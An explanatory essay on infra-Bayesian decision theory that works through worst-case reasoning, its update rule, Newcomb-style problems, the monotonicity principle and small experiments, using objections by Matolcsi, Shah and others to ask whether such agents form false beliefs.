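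Kosoy uses the worst case mainly because it provides guarantees. When the true environment fits a hypothesis from a collection the agent can learn, a patient enough agent gets at least about as much utility as the best policy for that hypothesis guarantees. Like Wald's bounds, this guarantee holds no matter who or what picks the environment. Kosoy says that assuming the best case gives no comparable guarantee. She also mentions an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want from a policy can be written as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

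When Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set, Kosoy answered that it would be an ordinary Bayesian again, with guarantees only for environments that match its prior. Being wrong about one part of the world could even stop it from learning about another. For example, suppose the even bits in a sequence are 1 with probability 60% and the odd bits with probability one third. An agent has two hypotheses:

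| | Chance that an even bit is 1 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 33% |
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 50% |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 40% |

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, but hypothesis B is closer on the odd bits, and under Bayes's theorem B's advantage outweighs A's. After a few thousand bits, a Bayesian will almost certainly be confident of B and treat the even bits as tosses of a fair coin. An infra-Bayesian can have a hypothesis that gives each even bit a 60% chance of being 1 and lets Murphy choose the odd bits, so no sequence of odd bits can count against it.

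On this view, the Bayesian has a false belief. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is simple enough to compute, because they consider only hypotheses in which it is. An infra-Bayesian agent claims only that some features of the world are simple.

Another reader objected that, in the worst case, he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that he doesn't choose policies with that in mind. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent will learn this and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown. But what is unknowable depends on which hypotheses the agent has. If the odd-numbered bits follow a simple pattern that none of its hypotheses includes, the agent will keep assuming that Murphy chooses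 them, however long it watches.

Kosoy also connects the worst case with an attitude, telling Filan that the mathematics can be thought of as a way of making risk-averse decisions and that this is why economists use it too. In the same interview she called infra-Bayesianism "sort of pessimistic", because it "imagines itself playing some kind of zero sum game". Appel says that guarding against the worst possibilities is ordinary risk aversion.

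If the hypotheses are credal sets, what Kosoy and Appel describe is closer to an ambiguity attitude than to "risk aversion". An agent that is certain that the urn is evenly split values a bet on red at 0.5, however much utility is at stake. Its valuation falls to 0.45 only when it gives some probability to an urn whose mix is unknown. Someone can have this attitude and also want guarantees, so these remarks don't contradict one another.

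They are harder to reconcile with Matolcsi's malevolent deity. In a footnote elsewhere, Matolcsi says that the agent just acts to get the most it can in the worst case the laws allow, but that acting as if it assumes the worst is functionally equivalent to assuming it.

That is true if assuming the worst means believing in an opponent who knows your whole policy, but not if it means expecting some particular bad environment, since the worst environment depends on the policy. Even when two agents act alike, they can interpret the same evidence differently. In Matolcsi's story, the agent guesses a few digits correctly and concludes that Murphy must be under some constraint, because otherwise the guesses would have failed. Someone who believed in Murphy would reason this way. Someone who used the minimum only to get a guarantee would say that a few lucky guesses are compatible with the hypothesis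 that anything can happen. Both then ignore that hypothesis, because it gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

### After the coin lands

Appel and Kosoy also wanted an update rule that would keep the agent to its original plan, unlike the earlier maximin agent that refused to look at a coin. Their introduction illustrates the problem with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails".

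In COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, it always gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them. It has four possible policies:

| If tails, say | If heads, say | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Minimum |
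|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" whatever happens. Murphy picks the environment but not how the coin lands, so the values are averages over both outcomes of the flip.

Now the coin lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so an agent that simply updates each of them learns nothing about which one it is in. Saying "heads" would get it 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would get it 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The two answers look equally good, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

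Appel and Kosoy's solution is to have the agent remember what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Each environment becomes a pair $(m, b)$. The measure $m$ consists of the environment's probabilities for histories that begin with heads, without rescaling them to sum to 1, and $b$ is the expected utility from histories that begin with tails. If $u$ is the utility of what happens from now on, an answer is worth

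$$\min_{(m,b)} \big[m(u) + b\big]$$

Here $m(u)$ is half of what the answer earns, because heads had a probability of one half. The agent planned to say "tails" if the coin landed tails, so $b$ is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

| | Say "heads" | Say "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.5 |

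Saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" only 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Changing what would have happened after tails can change both the agent's best answer and Murphy's choice. If the agent had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails, $b$ would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent should then say "heads" now, because that would guarantee 0.25, while "tails" would guarantee 0.

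Or suppose the agent has its original plan, but REVERSE HEADS pays 2.5 after tails instead of 0.5. Saying "heads" is then worth 1.25 in REVERSE HEADS and 1 in COPY, so Murphy picks COPY against that choice. Murphy does this even though COPY is the environment that rewards saying "heads" now that the coin has landed heads. In the original example, Murphy would have picked REVERSE HEADS. The agent has learned nothing new about its environment, and the two cases differ only in a payment it can no longer receive.

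An ordinary belief about which environment the agent is in shouldn't depend on such a payment. Kosoy told Filan that the update rule depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if the event had not happened. Bayes's theorem uses neither. If the updated set represents a belief, it is a belief about both which environment the agent is in and how well the whole plan does in each environment.

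Someone who believes in a real opponent could accept the rule only if they think the opponent foresaw their complete policy. Suppose Murphy chose COPY because the agent planned to say "tails" throughout. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent would do better to say "heads", which yields 1 in COPY. It should keep to the plan only if it thinks Murphy would have foreseen a change of mind and chosen REVERSE HEADS instead.

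The rule also solves the problem of unwanted information. In the earlier example, the ticket won on heads and red or on tails and black, and the maximin agent would swap it for a known 45% chance once it saw the coin. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to keep the ticket either way can see the coin and still keep it. After heads, it values keeping the ticket at $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ for any chance of red $q$, because it still counts the tails branch. Swapping is worth $0.5 \times 0.45$ from the heads branch plus $0.5(1-q)$ from the tails branch, which comes to only 0.375 in the worst case, where $q$ is 0.7.

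A reader asked why an agent that has already seen heads should care about what its earlier self wanted. Appel answered by asking what the reader would do in *counterfactual mugging*. In the version that Kosoy described to Filan, a powerful predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for \$100. If it lands tails, Omega gives \$1 million, but only to someone who would have paid the \$100 after heads. Before the toss, anyone would want to be someone who pays, since this is worth \$499,950 on average. Readers who would refuse to pay after seeing heads will probably not be convinced by the update rule either.

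Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, though in different mathematical terms. She and Appel combined the rule with reinforcement learning and applied it to problems involving predictors.

Appel and Kosoy allow only deterministic policies. If the agent could randomise without Murphy foreseeing the result, it could do better in the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. It could guarantee 0.625 by always saying "tails" after tails and saying "tails" three times in four after heads. Appel and Kosoy treat any random number generator as part of the environment, because it might be biased or the environment might be able to read it. The agent can therefore rely on a coin only under hypotheses in which the coin is fair, so Murphy's power over the coin depends on the hypothesis rather than on a general rule about who moves first.

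### Does the set describe reality?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, asked what determines the set. Shah imagined a sequence in which the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits from another agent, which seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse person might make a small bet that an odd bit will be 1. But if nobody can really model the other agent, an accurate description of reality might leave the odd bits entirely open, and the infra-Bayesian agent would then never bet on them.

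Appel replied that the agent can have one hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open and another that constrains them, so it might bet on them occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. Shah accepted this, but still thought that some fact about the world should determine the set. Otherwise, Kosoy seemed to be finding a set to rationalise Shah's behaviour instead of working out what to do from the facts.

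Gajdos and colleagues had raised much the same problem about Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, whose mathematics leaves out the agent's information. For credal sets, Kosoy answers clearly that the set is a claim about reality, namely that the true distribution is in it. In Gelb's example with Ellsberg's urn, someone who learns that at most 25 of the 100 balls are red should use the set of distributions that put the chance of red between 0 and 0.25. If 40 of the balls are red, the set is wrong, whatever anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

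Credal sets can't produce the cautious bet in Shah's example, though. If utility is proportional to money, the worst-case value of a bet at even odds rises or falls in proportion to the stake, so the agent should bet either everything or nothing. Kosoy had therefore already given Shah an example with a more general hypothesis, which allows measures that don't sum to 1. It has two measures. One gives outcome 0 a weight of 3 and outcome 1 a weight of zero, and the other gives outcome 1 a weight of 1 and outcome 0 a weight of zero. The agent starts with half a dollar and can bet at even odds. If it bets $x$ dollars on outcome 1, its value is

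$$\min\big[\,3(0.5 - x),\ 0.5 + x\,\big]$$

This is highest at $x = 0.25$, where both terms equal 0.75. The agent bets half its money.

A weight of 3 can't be a probability, so this hypothesis is harder to interpret as a claim about the world. Kosoy answers that a credal set guarantees a certain expected utility if the true distribution is in the set and guarantees nothing if it isn't, while a more general hypothesis guarantees an amount that varies with the true distribution. She compares the more general hypothesis to a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree. She says this comparison is exact for some families of hypotheses, where the hypothesis gives each distribution a degree of membership.

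In the example, the agent will have 25 cents after outcome 0 and 75 cents after outcome 1. If outcome 0 has probability $p$, its expected wealth is $0.75 - 0.5p$ dollars, so the guaranteed amount rises as outcome 1 becomes more likely. Hansen and Sargent's guarantee varied in a similar way, and their formula is a special case of $m(u) + b$, in which $m$ is any distorted model and $b$ is its entropy penalty. That formula also describes a risk-sensitive agent that trusts its model completely, so Kosoy is right to speak of risk aversion for these hypotheses.

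But this flexibility again makes it hard to separate belief from attitude. An agent would also value the bet at the smaller of $3(0.5 - x)$ and $0.5 + x$ if it knew nothing about the outcome and a dollar was worth three times as much to it after outcome 0. The factor of 3 could represent something about the world or something about what the agent wants. Kosoy made the comparison with fuzzy properties in reply to Shah, who had agreed about the mathematics but was confused about its philosophical implications. The comparison explains what the general hypotheses guarantee, but not which facts would make one of them the right hypothesis.

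### When Murphy has to predict correctly

In *Newcomb's problem*, Omega presents two boxes, and the agent can take either the first box alone or both. The second box contains \$1,000. Omega has already put \$1 million in the first box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both. Omega's predictions are always right, so agents who take only the first box leave with \$1 million and agents who take both leave with \$1,000. Yet the two boxes together always contain \$1,000 more than the first box alone.

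An infra-Bayesian agent can't directly express that Omega predicts its choice, because an environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy. But the agent can have a hypothesis containing one environment for each prediction. This isn't enough by itself, because Murphy would always choose the environment in which the first box is empty, and the agent would take both boxes to get the \$1,000.

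Appel and Kosoy therefore add what their introduction calls the *Nirvana trick*. If the agent ever does something that Omega did not predict, it receives infinite utility:

| The agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 | Infinite | \$1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Murphy never picks an environment where the prediction is wrong, because that would give the agent the best possible outcome. Taking one box therefore guarantees \$1 million, so the agent takes one box.

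If the agent plays the game repeatedly, it can start out treating the idea that somebody can predict it as one hypothesis among many. Matolcsi describes an agent that sometimes tries taking only one box. In an ordinary world, it finds that leaving a box behind gains it nothing and mostly stops doing so. If it is playing against Omega, it finds that the first box is full whenever it takes that box alone, and it comes to act on the hypothesis that somebody can predict it accurately.

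Taken literally, the hypothesis is that an agent who outwits Omega will be infinitely well off, which is an odd thing to believe. Kosoy told Filan that this is at least consistent with everything the agent will ever see, because Omega never makes a mistake. She and Appel later found a version without infinite rewards, in which the set of things that can happen after a wrong prediction is empty, making a wrong prediction impossible under the hypothesis. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the calculation is unchanged. In a later review of the introduction, Appel said the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally from the mathematics.

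Treating the minimum over an empty set as infinite makes sense if the minimum is a guarantee. A guarantee about every environment in which Omega predicts correctly isn't broken by what happens when Omega is wrong. So the infinite reward in that case, like Murphy's malice, isn't a forecast.

Shah asked whether the agent would make the same choice if everything were reversed, so that it assumed the best case and suffered an infinite loss after a wrong prediction. Kosoy said it would. A benevolent chooser would avoid wrong predictions to spare the agent that loss, which leaves \$1 million for taking one box and \$1,000 for taking both. Appel points out that the infinite loss works only if the agent assumes the best case. If it assumed the worst case instead, it would expect a wrong prediction whatever it did, so every policy would be equally bad.

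This use of Murphy involves very little hostility. Once wrong predictions are ruled out, each policy leaves exactly one environment, so the worst case and the best case are the same. The important assumptions are that whoever picks the environment knows the agent's policy and has a reason to avoid wrong predictions.

Murphy's hostility matters again when Omega can be wrong without anyone finding out. In a version with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. Omega puts it there only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the \$1,000 behind. Suppose the agent plans to do that, and to take both boxes if the million isn't there. Murphy can have Omega predict wrongly and leave the box empty. The agent then never sees the million, so it never proves Omega wrong, and it gets \$1,000. Planning to take both boxes in either case also guarantees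 \$1,000, so an infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer the plan that could win the million. A benevolent chooser in Murphy's place would put the million there for an agent that planned to leave the \$1,000, so here the best case and the worst case lead to different choices.

Kosoy suggested to Filan that a little noise would solve the problem. If the million has a small chance of appearing whatever Omega predicts, the agent has some chance of proving a wrong prediction wrong, and even a small chance of infinite utility is enough to make Murphy avoid the wrong prediction. If there is no noise already, the agent can add some by occasionally acting at random, though Kosoy found this a little hacky. She also thought it might be reasonable to accept the failure, because a fair problem shouldn't punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

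## Could an infra-Bayesian agent form false beliefs about a hostile world?

An infra-Bayesian agent can form false beliefs, but taking the minimum doesn't create them. One of its laws is false if the real environment breaks it. Suppose the agent is confident that the second urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls, when it holds 20. Its belief is then false, and its guarantee fails too. A bet on red that should have been worth at least 0.3 is worth only 0.2.

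A law can also be too loose. If the agent knows only that the urn holds between 0 and 100 red balls, it can't be wrong about the urn, but its worst-case chance of winning a bet on any single colour is zero. It would therefore choose a known 5% chance of the prize over a bet on red, even if 90 of the balls are red. Its ignorance leads it to a much worse bet in that case, although it has made no false claim.

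An infra-Bayesian agent uses the minimising environment to evaluate its options, without claiming that this environment is the real one. When an agent with the 30-to-70 law considers a bet on red, that environment is an urn with 30 red balls. Suppose someone draws from the urn a thousand times, replacing the ball each time, and gets 600 reds. Anyone who believed that the urn held 30 red balls would have to admit a mistake, but the agent would not, because its law also allows an urn with 60.

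A problem for this defence is Matolcsi's remark that acting as if you assume the worst is functionally equivalent to assuming it. The remark is fair for anyone affected by the agent's choices, since a needless precaution does the same damage whether it comes from a belief or a decision rule. But different evidence would correct the two agents, so they are equivalent only until they learn that there is no opponent. Someone who thinks a rival stocked the urn can drop the precaution on learning that a machine filled it. An infra-Bayesian agent that learns this will still value a bet on red at 0.3, unless it also has a law about how machines fill urns.

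### Lessons that Murphy might be faking

Matolcsi's digit-guessing agent learns the law "every fourth digit is 0" from its own successful guesses, since Murphy would have made them fail if he could. But Murphy might supply zeros for a long time to set up a more damaging lie, so the agent has to be ready to give up the law if its guesses start to fail.

The agent may only need to track its past losses, rather than remain permanently suspicious. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) proves this for *bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with separate payoffs, like a row of slot machines. The agent usually picks the option with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others less and less often.

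For example, suppose option A loses 0.4 per turn on average, and Murphy makes option B lose nothing for 100 turns and 1 on every turn after. If we ignore the occasional trials of A, the agent stays with B until its average loss there passes 0.4, which takes 67 bad turns. By then it has lost 67 over 167 turns, almost exactly what it would have lost with A. The agent did learn something false about B, but to deceive it, Murphy first had to give it 100 turns without loss.

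Matolcsi also describes a case in which the agent forms a harmful false belief. The digits spell out a message in Morse code, with a promise of a long run of good observations if the agent first makes a choice that hurts it for a while. The agent reasons that Murphy could choose to send such a message only if he had great control over the digits, and that he would then have used that control to hurt it directly. It concludes that a law forces Murphy to send the message and keep the promise. It makes the harmful choice, but the reward doesn't arrive, and a new message appears with an apology and another promise.

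The agent falls for this repeatedly only if its prior gives a lot of weight to laws about honest messages and very little to other laws that would produce messages. Matolcsi calls such a prior contrived, and shows that it can fool an ordinary Bayesian too. Still, the direction of the error is surprising. **The agent's false belief is that Murphy is more restricted than he really is, and it reached that belief by assuming that he was hostile.**

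### Does good luck count against Murphy?

Lucky guesses don't contradict the hypothesis that Murphy is unrestricted, but in the formal theory they can still remove it from consideration. Let $U$ be the utility that the agent's plan earns, on a scale from 0 to 1. An observation $L$ multiplies the weight of a hypothesis $H$ by

$$\min_{e \in H} E_e\big[1_L + 1_{\text{not }L}\,U\big] \;-\; \min_{e \in H} E_e\big[1_{\text{not }L}\,U\big]$$

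where $1_L$ is 1 if $L$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $1_{\text{not }L}$ is the reverse. The agent then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The first minimum is what the plan guarantees if everything goes perfectly after $L$, and the second is what it guarantees if everything after $L$ is worthless. If $H$ contains a single environment, the difference is just the probability of $L$, and the rule is Bayes's theorem.

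Suppose the agent guesses two digits and each right guess is worth 0.5. An unrestricted Murphy can make both guesses wrong. If the first guess is right, both minimums are 0, because Murphy could have taken the other branch and left the agent with nothing, so the unrestricted hypothesis loses all its weight. If the first guess is wrong, the minimums are 0.5 and 0, so the hypothesis keeps half its weight before rescaling, the same fraction as a hypothesis that the digits are fair coin tosses.

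Matolcsi's story is right that good luck eliminates the unrestricted Murphy and bad luck doesn't, but the agent hasn't discovered that the hypothesis is false. Appel interprets the multiplier as how much the agent has at stake after the observation, given what its plan would have earned otherwise. When the multiplier is zero, nothing the agent does from then on can raise the minimum under that hypothesis.

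### The hot stove

The same calculation leads to a stranger result if the agent knows something. Suppose it has the law that the second digit is always 0, while Murphy is free to choose the first. The agent can decide in advance what to do after a right or wrong first guess:

| When the agent guesses the second digit correctly | Total if the first guess is wrong | Total if the first guess is right | Minimum |
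|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only after a wrong first guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only after a right first guess | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two plans tie. The agent has to use what it knows after a wrong first guess, but after a right one it can waste the second guess without lowering its guarantee.

Matolcsi tells a story about an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent thinks an evil deity runs the world, so it isn't surprised when it rains or when it stubs its toe. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburnt hand, so the agent concludes that they can't just be bait. It has no plan for a world this good, and touches the stove to celebrate. Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because the agent makes this mistake only when enough good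 things happen that none of its laws explain.

Kosoy replied that an agent would touch the stove only to explore, just as early chemists did things that looked stupid but eventually led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring and had burned its hand many times, and found it odd that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that it would stop touching the stove.

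Kosoy then suggested requiring policies that remain best when the environment contains a little noise. This breaks the tie in the table. If there is a 10% chance that a fair coin, rather than Murphy, picks the first digit, always guessing the second digit correctly guarantees 0.525, while doing so only after a wrong first guess still guarantees 0.5. But Kosoy withdrew the general proposal, because two laws can both be true of the same world even if no policy is best for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes, because with a rich enough set of hypotheses it can never rule out that doing so has some benefit elsewhere.

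Another possible remedy is a law that limits the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove, so that good weather would no longer be surprising. Matolcsi objects that the agent would need to know the period over which to take the average. Increasingly long runs of good and bad luck could violate any law with a fixed period. A law about the agent's whole life might be impossible to test in time. For example, if a stove turned things to gold only after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would need half its life to discover this.

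An infra-Bayesian agent that touches the stove after finding a coin need not have a false belief. Its model still includes the law that stoves burn, but it has stopped caring about being burned because its worst case lies in a branch where it didn't find the coin.

### Suffering in unseen places

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerns harm to other people. Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures them for a hundred years. Suppose also that exact copies of suffering add little to the total badness. Matolcsi finds this plausible, because a computer that double-checks every step of a simulated person's life doesn't seem to make that person's suffering twice as bad.

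The agent can't see inside quarks, for example, so in the worst case they already contain enormous numbers of exact copies of this torture. One more adds almost nothing. The worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, however, because that would be good. To put numbers on this, let the torture be worth −100 if it happens anywhere, however many times, and the ice cream 1:

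| | If the torture already happens somewhere unseen | If it doesn't | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the deal | −99 | −99 | −99 |
| Refuse | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The agent accepts because it can't rule out that quarks are full of suffering, and neither can anyone else. It doesn't claim that they are. The defence that the minimising environment is not a belief therefore still holds, but it doesn't help the person the agent tortures.

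This is an example of the *monotonicity principle* from *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes an agent that searches for its own program inside a model of the universe and cares about which computations the universe runs. A person's suffering is one such computation, whatever it runs on. Kosoy explained to Filan that this agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any description of physics might leave out a finer level of detail. For example, something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people.

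In the worst case, then, any program the agent would like to prevent is already running, so the agent can only prefer more computations to fewer. When a reader asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy said that the destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world can never make things worse, whatever it contains. The reader pointed out that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know." Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

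Matolcsi thinks the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism in general if we assume that copies add little. Kosoy disagrees, because the argument also needs the assumption that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism includes that assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy thinks this is important for learning but does not know whether it is necessary.

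The numbers in the table support Kosoy. Suppose the agent also gives weight $w$ to a hypothesis that rules out hidden torture. Refusing is then worth $-100(1-w)$, while accepting is still worth −99, so the agent refuses if $w$ is greater than 0.01. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent could easily give such a hypothesis more than 1% of its weight. But since the agent can't look inside quarks, that weight has to come mostly from the prior its designer chose. In the original version of physicalism, the choice of prior doesn't help either, because every hypothesis leaves open the possibility that the torture is already happening.

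*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) shows that physicalism doesn't need the principle. Kosoy and Appel's method for determining which computations a universe runs always keeps the possibility that it runs all of them. Ogren's method discards possibilities in which more computations run than the agent's beliefs about physics require. An agent can then believe that a particular program isn't running and care about keeping it from running.

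Such an agent can be wrong, since the torture might be happening somewhere. But in the example it would then lose only an ice cream, because it would refuse a deal worth −99 and end up with −100. The original agent makes no false claim, but if there is no hidden torture, its choice leaves it 99 worse off. For the original agent, avoiding the harm that its caution would do is worth the risk of a false belief.

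The objection applies only to places the agent can't observe and has no laws about. A reader of Matolcsi's argument worried that an agent that assumes the worst would commit all kinds of horrors, since each would be an improvement on what it assumed. Another reader replied that the agent would see that the chair in the room was in one piece and learn that some law protected it, so it would have no reason to break the chair.

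### When sabotage would help

Another reader defended Murphy, up to a point, as a fair summary of ordinary life. People have arranged cities to suit themselves, and evolution has shaped our bodies, so random changes to either usually do harm. Pessimism about whatever you don't control is therefore reasonable. But some situations are worse than random. A meteorite shower would improve an old wartime minefield by setting off some of the mines. If a powerful enemy had designed a world to cause as much suffering as possible, sabotaging it would probably help. The reader feared that an infra-Bayesian agent would expect sabotage to do harm even in that world.

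Whether an infra-Bayesian agent would form false beliefs about a hostile world depends on its laws. Suppose an enemy has filled in a multiple-choice test so that it scores only 5%, and the agent can scramble the answers. Each question has five options, so random answers would score about 20%. If the agent has a law that scrambling produces random answers, it values scrambling at 0.2 and scrambles them. If it has no idea what scrambling does, the worst case is a score of zero, so it leaves the answers alone. If it gives weight $w$ to the random-answers law and the remaining weight to having no idea, it values scrambling at $0.2w$, which is more than the 0.05 it gets by leaving the answers alone when $w$ is greater than one quarter.

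The reader proposed measuring utility from the level that total disorder would produce and letting Murphy pull everything towards that level. Murphy would then work against an enemy's design as well as our own. This would help with the test but lose the guarantee, because a hostile opponent can push the score below 20%.

### Hypotheses that drop out

The agent's prior is the main limit on its pessimism. Appel's meteor hypothesis had no effect on the agent's choice because it made every action equally bad. A hypothesis that a meteor of bliss will make everything wonderful whatever the agent does would also have no effect, since it makes every action equally good.

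The reader who had raised the meteor objected that it wouldn't make all actions equal, because the agent could still spend its last hours saying goodbye. Appel agreed that an agent with a single hypothesis, covering both the ordinary gambling game and the meteor, would spend a lot of time on goodbyes, since the meteor would always be its worst case. But if the agent assigns 95% probability to the game and 5% to the meteor hypothesis, it will say goodbye only when this barely lowers its expected winnings in the game. If a phone call home is worth 0.1 under the meteor hypothesis, the agent will make the call only if it would lose less than about 0.005 in the ordinary game by doing so.

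An infra-Bayesian agent may take small precautions against disasters that it considers very unlikely. If it made a phone call as a precaution against a meteor, someone who saw only the call might conclude that the agent expected one.

### Inside a working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent whose memory holds a finite list of alternatives. The designers average alternatives with weights when they are willing to give probabilities, and otherwise list them side by side without weights. The agent takes the minimum over the list only when it calculates a policy's value, so nothing in its memory marks one alternative as the one it expects. With a single alternative, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in all four problems tested.

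In Aryal and colleagues' first test with unknown odds, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change on every turn. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4, and would have done so however often the first one paid out. If the true probabilities had stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, it would have earned an average of 0.3 less per turn than it could have on the first machine, indefinitely, without believing anything false. As they point out, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also have chosen the second machine.

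Their second test is more revealing. One machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent didn't know which was which. Some worlds were safe. In the risky ones, the better machine was also a trap that occasionally cost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which machine was better but none for whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a definite probability of risk. Regret is how far an agent fell short of the best policy for someone who knew everything:

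| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right probability, and far better than one with the wrong probability. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian's. The figures fit runs of 100 turns. If so, the agent typically played the better machine once and then avoided it, which also gave up the chance to collect evidence that the machine was safe.

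The agent's memory contains a safe alternative and a risky one, with no weights on either. It therefore holds no false belief in the trap, though an observer who saw it avoid the better machine in safe worlds might say that it did. Even a Bayesian who behaved this way need not think a trap is likely. The figures also fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each play of the trapped machine. The better machine is then worth 0.4 more per play than the other in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. A Bayesian who knew which machine paid more, and considered one play at a time, would avoid that machine whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%.

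In this implementation, the agent would have held a false belief if the designers had left either alternative off the list. Without the risky alternative, it would have been wrong about the risky worlds and played the trap. Without the safe one, it would have been wrong about the safe worlds but still made the same choice as with the full list, as long as the risky alternative was always the worse one.

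### A pessimist with probabilities

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a different pessimistic agent in 2020. It has a list of complete models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes's theorem. It selects models in order from the most probable until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold, and picks the policy whose worst case across those models is best. Raising the threshold makes the agent more pessimistic, because it also considers less probable models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, and does so less often as it learns.

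An observer can look up this agent's beliefs. Suppose it gives one model a probability of 95% and another 4%, with the threshold at 98%. Both models count, and if a policy does worse under the second, that model determines the policy's value. The agent then plans for the worst case while believing that it is very unlikely.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before, and will eventually do at least about as well as its mentor. The proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. If it isn't, the agent can become confident of a false model and stop considering better ones when it works out the worst case. When Cohen pointed out the resemblance to infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy replied that the two theories solve different problems. Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to avoid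 *traps*, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo, whereas infra-Bayesianism uses it to cope with a world that none of the agent's models fully describes. Infra-Bayesianism does not yet have a good account of traps.

### When there really is an opponent

A belief in an opponent is sometimes true, as it is for a chess player or for a bank's security team facing thieves who study its defences. Kosoy told Filan that existing work on learning to play zero-sum games is equivalent to an infra-Bayesian problem. If the opponent knows the agent's policy, wants the opposite of what the agent wants, and can do anything the infra-Bayesian law allows, the agent is correct to predict the worst case.

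Aryal and colleagues also tried their agent on *Death in Damascus*, a problem with a hostile predictor. Death predicts which of two cities the agent will flee to and waits for it there. In their experiments, a perfect predictor knows how likely the agent is to make each choice, but not how its private randomisation will turn out. If the agent and Death each go to Damascus with probability $p$, the agent escapes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent finds the best policy in problems of this kind, including some that require randomising.

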